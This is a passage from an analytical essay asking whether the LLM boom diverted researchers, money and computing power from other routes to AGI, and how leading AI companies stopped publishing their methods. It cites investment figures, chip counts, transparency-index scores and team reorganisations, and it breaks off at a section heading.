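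Their figures give a rough estimate of the share of AI papers that would have to be about LLMs for other AI research to have shrunk. In 2017, 40 of every 100 computer-science papers were about AI, and almost none of those can have been about LLMs in the present sense. If the total number of papers had stayed the same until 2025, there would be 55 AI papers for every 40 in 2017, and other AI research would have shrunk only if more than 15 of those 55, or 27 per cent, were about LLMs. If the total had doubled, the share would have to be more than 64 per cent. Even if the share was lower, other AI research could have grown less than it would have without the boom.

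In an earlier study, first released in 2020, Klinger and colleagues analysed the topics of AI papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post work before formal publication. They found that the diversity of topics had stagnated in the preceding years. Research involving companies covered a narrower range of topics than academic research and had more influence. Company researchers also tended to specialise in deep-learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power, at the expense of other AI methods.

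This study predates ChatGPT and covers deep learning, a much wider category than LLMs. It is useful here mainly as history, because it shows that large companies were already associated with a narrower kind of AI while they were still publishing openly. Klinger and colleagues also quote a 2021 paper in which the linguist Emily Bender and others warned that the focus on large language models was drawing researchers away from directions that required fewer resources.

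### Two research groups

Changes at Microsoft and Google in 2026 show in more detail how companies redirect researchers. Langford helped found Microsoft's AI Frontiers group in 2023 because he thought research there needed more organisation to compete after ChatGPT. The group grew to about 50 people. Much of its work was on agents, systems in which an LLM carries out tasks by itself. Several members in New York worked on new training methods and a redesigned transformer.

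In early September 2026 the company moved the group into Microsoft AI, a much larger division. Langford describes its leaders' philosophy as "scaling, and aggressively not research", with most of the effort going into obtaining and refining data. He left because he could not get new ideas used there, or even seriously considered. He says all the group's other founding leaders seem to have reached a similar conclusion.

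Microsoft Research describes the change more positively on its *AI Frontiers* page, saying that the lab is now part of Microsoft AI and will pursue the same goal of cutting-edge research on agents and models. Langford and Microsoft agree that the lab was reorganised but disagree about how this affected its research. Langford was close to the events but has an obvious grievance, and Microsoft's promise, made two weeks after the merger, is weak evidence that the research will continue as before. His departure and the end of the group as a separate organisation are better established than the motives he attributes to its new managers.

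The group existed because of the LLM boom and its ideas were mostly about LLMs, so this is not a clear case of the boom squeezing out other ideas. Langford's example of what Microsoft is missing is a modified transformer, which experiments at the Chinese company ByteDance suggest could perform as well as a standard model twice its size. Neglecting such work would slow progress towards AGI only if LLMs lead to AGI or contribute to it. Chollet would presumably count the group as part of the problem.

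The AlphaFold team's work at Google DeepMind was further from LLMs. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*, that most of the AlphaFold papers' original authors had changed jobs within the company in the past year. Google confirmed that they had moved to projects involving its Gemini LLM and to areas such as enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics. Others had moved to Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that works on drug discovery, and almost a quarter of the full-time DeepMind authors had left.

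Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's vice-president of research, said that for nine years the company had organised its science around grand challenges, each with a concrete goal. It is now also building Gemini-powered systems to help scientists with many kinds of problem, while competing with OpenAI and Anthropic to develop agents. Its strategy has changed in the direction Chollet describes, although the list of destinations shows that much of the specialised science continues.

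The careers of the best-known members fit his account more closely. According to a Chinese report on the same story, 凤凰网科技's *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026), John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, and Jonas Adler, another AlphaFold researcher, had moved earlier in the year to a Google team that was trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic in AI coding. In June both left for Anthropic with their colleague Alexander Pritzel. If progress depends heavily on a few exceptional people, moves like these matter more than the averages.

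They do not necessarily reflect a scientific judgement that LLMs are the way to AGI. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, interviewed current and former DeepMind employees about the recent departures. The employees mentioned aggressive recruitment by rivals, frustration at being behind, and the chance to acquire shares in AI companies before these went public. Rewards of this kind would keep everyone on method A in the numerical case, whatever they thought of method B.

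There is also a much simpler reason to break up the team, which is that its members needed a new problem. Randolph writes in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that AlphaFold had largely done what it was built to do and that researchers elsewhere were already carrying its work forward. AlphaFold was never a route to AGI, and Goldfeder and colleagues cite it as a model of what AI can achieve by specialising. Its break-up would support the delay claim only if its members, or DeepMind's habit of attacking one hard problem at a time, would otherwise have produced something AGI needs.

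### Whether researchers converge because language models work

The most obvious explanation for this movement is that LLMs work. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes current models as capable of many long and complicated tasks without human oversight, and reports little hard evidence that larger models will stop improving soon. Even Langford, who thinks an exclusive focus on scaling is misguided, concedes that there is plenty of evidence that bigger models are better and that the returns to scale are far more predictable than the returns to research. A manager could choose scaling because of this evidence rather than because it was fashionable.

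Lu and colleagues accept that convergence can be efficient. On the view of science associated with the historian Thomas Kuhn, researchers normally spend long periods working out the consequences of one shared approach, and a field that never did so would leave its best ideas half-finished. Lu and colleagues object that convergence can leave a field with too little variety to build a successor. They think a field can develop its leading approach and still keep enough variety if its institutions reward people for maintaining it.

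The success of LLMs is good evidence that researchers weren't foolish to join in, but it is weaker evidence against Chollet's view, because he already accepts that LLMs are useful. Researchers may choose LLMs for the good salaries, quick results and large community, which would be just as attractive if another approach were the better route to AGI. Their move to LLMs is therefore stronger evidence that LLMs are useful than that they will lead to general intelligence. It is still some evidence for both, since a system that keeps mastering new kinds of work is less likely to be an off-ramp from the path to AGI.

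Neural networks offer the best historical argument for protecting unpopular research. Lu and colleagues point out that neural networks, which now dominate AI, were a minority program for decades after the field had largely discarded them. Klinger and colleagues quote the AI researcher Joshua Tenenbaum, who was encouraged by the history of backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how to adjust a neural network. For decades, he said, it was "cool math that didn't really accomplish anything", until faster computers and better engineering made it useful. Tenenbaum hoped his own work would have a similar history, though he thought it might take another couple of decades.

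But this history also suggests that a fairly small group can sustain an approach, and that adding researchers may do little until suitable machines exist. If Hooker is right, doubling the number of neural-network researchers in 1990 would have hastened deep learning less than an earlier supply of cheap graphics processors would have. People who work on alternatives today are less likely to be waiting for a chip that nobody has invented, so their progress depends more on how many of them there are and on whether anyone will pay for the computing power they need.

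## Where the money and computing power went

Private investors put about six times as much money into AI companies in 2025 as in 2019. Funding for alternatives to LLMs could therefore have grown even if they lost most of their share of the total.

### Private investment

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts venture capital and similar deals for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million. Its closest category to LLM companies is generative AI, which also includes makers of image and video models. The 2019 company counts in the table come from MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), which reprints figures from the index's previous edition.

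| Measure | 2019 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI companies | $58.2 billion | $344.7 billion | 5.9-fold |
| All corporate investment in AI, including acquisitions and share offerings | $103.3 billion | $581.7 billion | 5.6-fold |
| Newly funded AI companies | 1,198 | 3,499 | 2.9-fold |
| Newly funded generative AI companies | 21 | 311 | 15-fold |

Generative AI companies received $170.9 billion in private investment in 2025, more than three times as much as in 2024. Their share of private AI investment rose from at most 38 per cent to almost 50 per cent. Other AI companies received $173.8 billion, three times what all AI companies received in 2019, or about 2.4 times after inflation.

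LLMs did not leave the rest of AI short of money, but most of the rest is not looking for another route to AGI. It includes companies that apply AI to medicine, finance, cybersecurity and driving, and companies that build data centres, which may well serve LLMs.

Investment is much more concentrated than the founding of new companies. Generative AI accounted for 9 per cent of newly funded companies in 2025, down slightly from 10 per cent in 2024. A single $40 billion funding round by OpenAI equalled almost a quarter of the year's generative AI investment. Founders were still starting many other kinds of AI company, but investors put their largest sums into a few LLM developers.

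Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held generative AI companies* (2026) warns that these figures exclude public funding, companies' internal research and all publicly traded companies, and may misclassify some firms. Google and Meta are therefore missing, although both develop LLMs and also fund work on alternatives. Together, they and other companies spend more on equipment than the private investment total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts capital spending on AI chips and data centres at close to $1 trillion a year.

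### Computing power

In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. OpenAI's total had grown 17-fold in two years. It used roughly half for research and training and half to serve customers.

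The five companies together had about 6.1 million chips, or 38 per cent of the 16 million that Epoch AI estimates were running worldwide. If chips take six months to install instead of three, only about 12 million were running and the five had half of them. The rest ran smaller companies' LLMs, the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media, and models for images, biology and robotics. A good deal of AI computing therefore still has nothing to do with LLMs, though little of it is likely to go into research on other routes to AGI.

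Universities have fallen a long way behind companies. The private sector's share of AI computing power rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025, according to Epoch AI, while the share held by governments and universities fell below 20 per cent. Yet public-sector computing power still grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, which comes to 34-fold over six years. (Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives a similar rate, 1.9, for the leading public systems.)

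Public researchers whose ideas work on a small scale have far more computing power available than in 2019, if the public machines are open to them. But those who have to compete with the best LLMs have fallen further behind, because the computing power used to train those models has grown four- or fivefold a year. Even fourfold growth comes to about 4,000-fold over six years. Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models that Stanford HAI lists for 2025, universities produced one, and collaborations between them produced five.

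Governments have also provided computing power and money. In January 2024 the US National Science Foundation began a pilot programme that gives academic researchers access to computing power, some of it donated by companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. China's state investment funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, according to Stanford HAI. That is equivalent to more than half of all private investment in AI in 2025, but the estimate does not show how much of it supported alternatives to LLMs.

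### What alternative approaches have raised

Some of the money and people that LLMs brought into AI have since moved to other approaches. *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI* (O'Brien, 2026) describes Louis Castricato, who decided in his eighth year of studying LLMs that the fundamental research on them was finished. He left his doctoral studies and founded Overworld, which builds world models for video games. One of its backers, Kindred Ventures, has also invested in other world-model companies, and Kindred's co-founder Steve Jang expects that there will be many types of model in the future.

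The table lists the largest sums that Transformer reports for companies of this kind, along with one much smaller company that takes a different approach.

| Company | Founder or co-founder | Approach | Money raised | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun | World models that predict a simplified description of what will happen, not every word or pixel | Over $1 billion | 2026 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | Reinforcement learning without human data | Over $1 billion | April 2026 |
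| World Labs | Fei-Fei Li | World models of three-dimensional spaces | $1 billion | 2026 |
| Odyssey | Oliver Cameron | World models | $310 million | 2026 |
| Unreasonable Labs | Yuan Cao | An LLM combined with symbolic reasoning | $13.5 million | March 2026 |

The total is a little over $3.3 billion. It excludes Ndea (Chollet and Knoop's company) and Sutskever's company, whose $3 billion would nearly double it. Sutskever has not explained what his company is building, so it is unclear whether it belongs in the table. The total also excludes projects inside large companies. Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all have teams working on world models, but their budgets for this work are not public.

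Alternatives to large language models had substantial funding before the boom. DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, did its best-known research of the 2010s largely on reinforcement learning. It reported a loss of £477 million (about $600 million) for 2019, which its parent company covered. DeepMind also had some income, so it spent more than it lost, but not all of its spending went to alternative routes to AGI, since it also worked on AlphaFold and on products for Google. If the five companies in the table spend their $3.3 billion over three years, they will spend $1.1 billion a year, nearly twice DeepMind's 2019 loss.

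These sums are very small compared with the budget of a leading LLM company. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, according to a Financial Times report cited in Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026). At that rate, it would take OpenAI about five weeks to spend everything the five companies have raised. OpenAI has since committed about $50 billion to computing power for 2026 alone. In November, Anthropic was preparing to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The sale would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion, at least 17 times the five companies' total.

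Spending on LLMs is a poor guide to how much money an alternative approach needs. Much of that money goes to serving customers, an expense that a company without a product doesn't have. A billion dollars is a large research budget for a new company, regardless of how much OpenAI spends.

### Why the new money may not make up for the boom

These companies received their money late. Lu and colleagues date the narrowing of computer-science research to 2017, and all the sums in the table date from 2026. If researchers neglected a promising idea in the years between, that delay has already happened, and the new money can only speed up the work from now on.

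Some of the money also moved existing work to new companies instead of adding to it. Silver led reinforcement-learning research at DeepMind from 2013 until 2026. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist, and Meta had already built a robot controller based on the kind of world model that AMI Labs is developing. The new companies may give them more freedom and larger teams, but the increase in research is smaller than the headline sums suggest, particularly if their old employers have cut back on the same work. Both cases also count against Chollet's view that LLMs took everything, since two of the biggest LLM developers were paying prominent researchers to work on alternatives throughout the boom.

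Investors have favoured people who were already famous. Companies founded by LeCun, Silver and Li raised about 90 per cent of the total. Unreasonable Labs, whose founder also came from DeepMind but is much less well known, raised less than 0.5 per cent. Choosing this way is sensible when nobody has a product to judge, but it does little to help a student with an unfamiliar idea. If the missing step towards AGI comes from someone unknown, as Chollet and Knoop hoped when they opened their prize to everyone, venture capitalists may not find that person.

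LLM companies have probably also made research more expensive for everyone else. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, which means a fixed budget buys about 23 per cent less computing power. It names OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause. Anthropic itself blamed a fall in its third-quarter profit margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing, according to the investment-research site Sacra.

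The price rise may be temporary. By late 2026, The Information was reporting unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental prices. AI chips have typically become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, so the price rise set buyers back by roughly one year. LLM companies' orders also help pay for improvements in chips.

Salaries may be a more lasting problem. In 2025 Meta offered top researchers very large pay packages to join its AI lab. A university or small company that wanted to hire the same researchers would have had to match those offers or persuade them to take much less. It is hard to say how many of them would otherwise have worked on alternatives to large language models.

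It is unclear whether all the money raised for alternatives to LLMs is funding them. Cao's system at Unreasonable Labs contains an LLM, and the company's founder thinks researchers should add a symbolic procedure to the LLM rather than abandon it. "World model" is also a loose term. Li has complained that people apply it to a video generator, an LLM that improvises a game and a physics simulator. Alexandre LeBrun, the chief executive of AMI Labs, predicted in March that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise funding. Adding up investment under that label will therefore overstate the variety of research it supports.

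### What a collapse in LLM investment might do

If alternatives now depend on money that LLMs attracted, they could lose it when enthusiasm for LLMs fades. In November 2026, a Stanford-based panel of experts concluded that investment in data centres and chips had surpassed earlier booms and that AI was "not yet paying its way" (Constantin, *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, 2026). OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13 billion, well under half of what it spent. *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (The Information, 2026) indicates that the company will need much more money from investors.

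Anthropic is less exposed to a fall in investment. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. Such a fall would therefore hurt some LLM developers much more than others, and might not end the boom altogether.

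In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that AI had failed to deliver what its researchers had promised. Support for AI then ended at most British universities. The US defence research agency, now called DARPA, also cut its funding for open-ended AI research in the 1970s. These cuts hit many kinds of AI at once because funders had lost confidence in the whole subject. One of Lighthill's main criticisms was that the number of combinations a program had to search grew out of control, which is still the main difficulty with program search.

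The slump of the late 1980s was more selective. Companies had invested heavily in expert systems, which follow rules drawn from interviews with human specialists, and in special computers to run them. The market for those computers collapsed in 1987, and DARPA again reduced its support. But research on neural networks, then an alternative approach, was growing after a 1986 paper made backpropagation widely known. Neural networks later fell out of favour too. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began a modest programme that helped Geoffrey Hinton, LeCun and others keep working on them.

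In a smaller, more recent slump, private investment in AI fell from $145.4 billion in 2021 to $104.3 billion in 2023, when interest rates were rising and investors were cautious about technology companies in general. The number of newly funded AI companies fell by 15 per cent in 2022 but was above its old level a year later.

A collapse now could resemble the 1970s more than the 1980s, because the same kinds of investor fund both LLMs and their alternatives. A company with no revenue, such as AMI Labs or Ineffable Intelligence, would struggle to raise another billion dollars, but it could use the billion it already had to hire researchers and rent chips more cheaply while its competitors shrank. All of this is speculative, because the two large slumps happened when AI was a much smaller field that had far fewer customers and depended mainly on government grants.

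### What the figures imply about a delay

If the LLM boom caused all generative AI investment in 2025, and all other AI investment would have happened anyway, the field is roughly twice as large as it would have been without the boom. The growth factor in the delay formula is then about two. If investment would have stayed at its 2019 level without the boom, the factor is about six.

The factor could also be close to one. Corporate investment in AI grew 7.1-fold between 2013 and 2019, faster than in the following six years. If the earlier rate had continued, AI would have had at least as much money without the LLM boom. That seems unlikely, since such growth becomes harder to sustain as the sums get larger, but AI was clearly attracting a lot of new money before ChatGPT. A factor of two is a reasonable central guess, and anything from one to six is defensible. The number of researchers has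 probably grown less than the money, because some of the money went to higher salaries and more expensive chips. The tenfold growth in the earlier worked examples therefore overstated the boom's effect.

The share going to alternatives is even harder to estimate. In 2019 DeepMind and OpenAI were the companies most openly trying to build AGI. DeepMind concentrated on reinforcement learning, and OpenAI was still using it to control a robot hand and play video games, so half is a plausible share for that year. For 2026, the five companies' $1.1 billion a year is about 2 per cent of what OpenAI alone plans to spend on computing. Leaving out the cost of serving customers and adding the large companies' own projects might raise the share to 5 or 10 per cent.

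If the field doubled while the share going to alternatives fell from 50 to 10 per cent, alternatives have 40 per cent of the effort they would have had without the boom. With the earlier assumptions about secrecy and duplicated work, four years at that level would delay AGI by 2.2 years. But the comparison with DeepMind suggests that alternatives may have about twice as much money as in 2019. If their funding would otherwise have stayed at the 2019 level, the same four years would delay AGI by only two weeks. The funding figures are compatible with either result. They more firmly support Chollet's view that the new money could have been spread more widely, because that view depends on the fall in share, which is large on all of these estimates.

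## How leading companies stopped publishing their methods

The delay estimates so far assume that secrecy makes researchers 30 per cent less efficient, which is a made-up figure. The real loss depends partly on what the companies kept secret and when they started.

A company that builds an LLM can withhold its weights (the trained parameters), which outsiders need to run or adapt the model. It can also withhold its methods, meaning the network's design and how the company trained it. It can withhold the training data, which outsiders need to reproduce the model or to check whether the data included a test's questions. If it withholds negative results, other people repeat experiments that have already failed. Methods and negative results matter most to the delay claim, because researchers can learn from them even when working on a different approach.

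### From the transformer to GPT-4

*Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, withheld almost nothing. It gave the equations and training settings, used public collections of translated sentences, and reported that the largest model had trained for three and a half days on eight chips. The researchers also released their code.

OpenAI's founders expected from early on to become less open. In January 2016, a month after the company's launch, Sutskever emailed his co-founder Elon Musk that it would make sense to share less as they got closer to building AI, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". He thought openness was good for recruitment for the time being. OpenAI published this email in 2024, during a dispute with Musk, but it had already said in its 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing.

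In February 2019, OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2 but released only the smallest of the model's four versions, because it feared that people would use the largest to produce fake news and spam. It released the others in stages, ending with the largest in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

In 2020, OpenAI published GPT-3's design, training settings and most of its data sources, but it sold access to the model and never released the weights. It said that sales would pay for research, that few outsiders could run such a large model anyway, and that it could cut off customers who misused it. A competitor with enough chips could still use the paper to build a similar model.

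OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, is about 100 pages long and mainly covers test results and safety. It leaves out the model's size, design, hardware, data and training method. OpenAI said it withheld these details because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Sutskever told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to become more important later. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly in the past.

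| Model | Design and size | Training data | Computing power | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (Google, June 2017) | Published | Public | Published | Training code released |
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, February 2019) | Published | Described | Not stated | Released in stages |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, May 2020) | Published | Mostly described | Published | Withheld |
| PaLM (Google, April 2022) | Published | Described | Published | Withheld |
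| GPT-4 (OpenAI, March 2023) | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| PaLM 2 (Google, May 2023) | Mostly withheld | General terms only | Not stated | Withheld |
| Gemini 1.0 (Google, December 2023) | General terms, with sizes for the smallest versions | General terms only | Types of chip only | Withheld |

### Whether OpenAI did it single-handedly

The order of events gives Chollet some support. Google described PaLM in detail in 2022, but when it released PaLM's successor two months after OpenAI's report on GPT-4, it withheld the model's size and design.

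But Google had changed its policy before that report came out. The Washington Post reported that in February 2023 Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that the company would share papers only after it had turned the work into products. Nolan writes that Google had declared a "code red" after the launch of ChatGPT because it feared for its search business. Google was therefore reacting to a competitor's product, not to OpenAI's example of secrecy. It would probably have reacted the same way to any company that used its published research to threaten its main source of income.

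Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, explained in March 2023 that it generally did not publish research that makes AI more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. It thus agreed with Chollet that secrecy slows AI down, but considered this an advantage. Meta, which earned its money from advertising and had no LLM business to protect, instead gave researchers the weights of its first Llama model in February 2023, along with a detailed paper.

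OpenAI was the first to withhold nearly everything about a leading model, and ChatGPT gave Google a strong reason to do the same. But "single-handedly" is an exaggeration, as is the idea that publication at the frontier had stopped by 2020. DeepMind published its paper on how to balance a model's size against the amount of training data in March 2022, and it influenced the whole industry. By June 2024, the leading companies had been withholding their main methods for about 15 months. On the simple model of delay, secrecy could have delayed AGI by at most those 15 months by then, even if it had stopped all progress.

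### DeepMind's publication rules

In April 2025 the Financial Times, which had spoken to seven current and former Google DeepMind researchers, reported that the company had made it harder for its scientists to publish. According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which reproduces part of the report, DeepMind now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to convince several members of staff that a paper was worth publishing. "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," one current researcher said.

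DeepMind answered that it remained committed to advancing AI research while balancing its strategic and competitive interests, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025).

A six-month wait is not very long in scientific publishing, where journal review often takes longer. Papers that are never published do more harm, but the report includes no count of them.

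Three former researchers said that DeepMind was most reluctant to publish ideas that competitors could use and results that made Gemini look worse than other models. It also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. If Chollet is right that LLMs have fundamental limits, results that show models' weaknesses would persuade researchers to try something else, but the companies best placed to produce them have a commercial reason not to publish them. Secrecy could therefore worsen the diversion of researchers into LLMs.

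Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, told The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) that it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing a project like AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. AlphaFold 3, the latest version at the time, partly supports her view. DeepMind described it in *Nature* in May 2024 but did not release the code until November, after other scientists had protested, and gave the weights only to academic researchers. DeepMind was therefore already less open about some of its work outside LLMs before the Financial Times report.

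### Measuring what companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their most important model. Thirty-four questions cover what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its distribution and use. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers collected public information on the other six. Two researchers scored each answer independently and agreed 89 per cent of the time. The companies could then dispute their scores.

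Companies averaged 41 out of 100 on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. Among the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second in 2023 to last and second-to-last in 2025.

The fall in the average is less informative than it looks, because the researchers rewrote the test and the group of companies changed. Only nine of the 100 questions are unchanged, 55 are new, and several of the rest are stricter. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, and fewer companies than before described the stages of training and what each was for.

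The total score is also a poor measure of scientific openness, because many questions concern matters such as privacy, customers and terms of use. A company could publish a major advance in training and gain only a few points. The scores by topic are more useful. The table shows the percentage of questions on each topic that six large developers answered adequately.

| Topic | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | DeepSeek | Alibaba |
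|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and content of the training data | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Computing power | 0 | 0 | 11 | 22 | 44 | 11 |
| Design of the model | 0 | 25 | 0 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Risks | 60 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Measures against those risks | 80 | 80 | 40 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

OpenAI and Anthropic explain a good deal about the dangers of their models and how they try to reduce those dangers, but hardly anything about how they build the models. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which released the weights of the models in question, do roughly the opposite. All of these companies are secretive about data.

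Other counts show the same trend. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI lists for 2025, 80 came without their training code and only four had fully open code. In 2020, about as many models had fully open code as came without it. Companies on their own produced 17 of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2021 and 19 of those of 2022, but only six of those of 2024. These figures leave out joint work with universities, which must still be considerable, since Google alone contributed to seven of the top 100 papers of 2024.

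### What the companies still publish

The leading American companies haven't stopped publishing altogether. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and several universities produced between January 2020 and March 2025. They classed 1,178 of these, or 12 per cent, as research on safety and reliability. The companies' research in this category concentrates on alignment (making models behave as their developers intend) and on testing models before release.

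Some of this work is useful well beyond safety. In 2022 OpenAI published a detailed account of how it trained a model to follow instructions using people's judgements of its answers, and ChatGPT was built partly on that method.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also publish mathematical proofs that their systems have found, some in a form that a computer can check. Mathematicians can build on a proof without knowing anything about the model that produced it, but the proof does little to help anyone build a similar model.

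OpenAI did much the same with o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. It published graphs showing that the model performed better with more reinforcement learning and with more time to work on a problem. But it did not describe the training method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons. Other companies learned that the approach worked, which was valuable in itself, but had to figure out how to do it themselves.

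Several companies also release the weights of smaller or weaker models. Google does this with its Gemma series, and in August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two reasoning models, its first open-weight LLMs since GPT-2. Outsiders can run and modify these models, though OpenAI did not publish the training data or a full description of the training.

### Rivalry, lawsuits and danger

What companies withhold is evidence of their motives. Concern about misuse is a reason to withhold the weights of a powerful model, since anyone who has them can remove the safeguards and no one can recall them. It is also a reason to withhold a method that would let someone else build an equally dangerous model. But it doesn't explain refusing to publish results that make a company's own model look bad. A six-month embargo also makes more sense as a commercial measure, because a dangerous method is usually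 still dangerous six months later, while a lead over competitors may be gone.

The early warnings about danger also look exaggerated now, at least for the models they concerned. Anyone can now download models far more capable than GPT-2, which OpenAI was afraid to release. The same fear may still be justified for current models, which can do much more harm.

Wan and colleagues attribute the secrecy about data partly to lawsuits, since a company that lists its sources may be giving evidence to the copyright holders who are suing it. They suggest companies keep quiet about computing power because they see it as a competitive advantage. But they think such pressures can't fully explain the secrecy, because IBM faces some of them too and answered every question about what went into its model.

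IBM, however, had less to lose by publishing. It told the researchers that its model had cost about $10 million to build, and few competitors would want to copy it. OpenAI depended on having better models than its competitors for most of its revenue. A company's choice to publish may reflect the value of its secrets more than its commitment to openness.

### Developers who publish more

Chinese companies have published some of what the American companies withhold. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model, from December 2024, gives the model's size and design, the amount of training data and the number of chip-hours used in the final training run. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model comparable to o1, with its weights and an account of how reinforcement learning had produced it. The paper includes a section on two methods that failed. One rewarded the model for each correct step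 in its working, and the other used a search procedure like the one in DeepMind's game-playing systems. Companies seldom publish such failures, although other researchers need to know about them. DeepSeek did not release its training data.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese technology publication 36Kr in 2024 that secrecy gives a company only a temporary advantage when technology is changing quickly. He said that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing and that it helped the company attract talented people, much as Sutskever had argued in 2016. Openness also helps a company that is behind to win users and a reputation. If Chinese companies are open mainly for that reason, they may become more secretive as they catch up.

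In 2025, Alibaba released the weights of its main Qwen 3 models with a technical report, but withheld the weights of the larger Qwen3-Max. Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K2 model that year and published a description of a new training technique.

Chinese companies were still the leading developers of open-weight models in October 2026. Lambert (2026) writes in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that before that month, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models were better than any Western one. The latest major releases were Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in August, and Lambert wondered why neither company had released anything since. A company can release a model's weights without explaining how it trained the model. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave DeepSeek and Alibaba scores of only 32 and 26, even though both companies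 release their weights.

Meta has changed its policy several times. It described Llama 3 in a long paper in 2024 but introduced Llama 4 the next year with a blog post and a short summary of the model's properties. In April 2026 it withheld the weights of its next major model, Muse Spark, which Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) calls a clean break from the Llama series.

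By August Meta was promoting openness again. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company released small models that can run on a laptop and promised to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in an essay that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and that America needed open models to compete with those from DeepSeek and Moonshot.

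Three weeks later, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would open that model too (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). Constantin adds that European law gives companies little reason to open their most powerful models, because the EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models does not cover them.

In October Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which Lambert considers the strongest American open model by a wide margin. It kept its more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, gave security and performance as the reasons. Meta's policy is now much like that of OpenAI and Google, although the models it gives away are closer to its best.

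Some researchers are trying to reverse the trend. On 30 June 2026 Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks and the AI search company Perplexity, held a meeting called Open Frontier in San Francisco through his Laude Institute. *The AI frontier is closing* (Heath, 2026) reports that he warned that control of AI was being "pulled back behind closed doors" and told the researchers there that this was happening through a series of decisions by people like them. Participants worried that talent, data and computing power were concentrating in a few closed labs. The Information reported that month that Konwinski had also been urging academics to stay out of the big technology companies and publish their work openly.

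## How much secrecy slows discovery

When a company hides a method that works, other researchers have to find it for themselves or go without it. The time they take to find it is the most direct evidence of how much the secrecy slows them down.

### From o1 to R1

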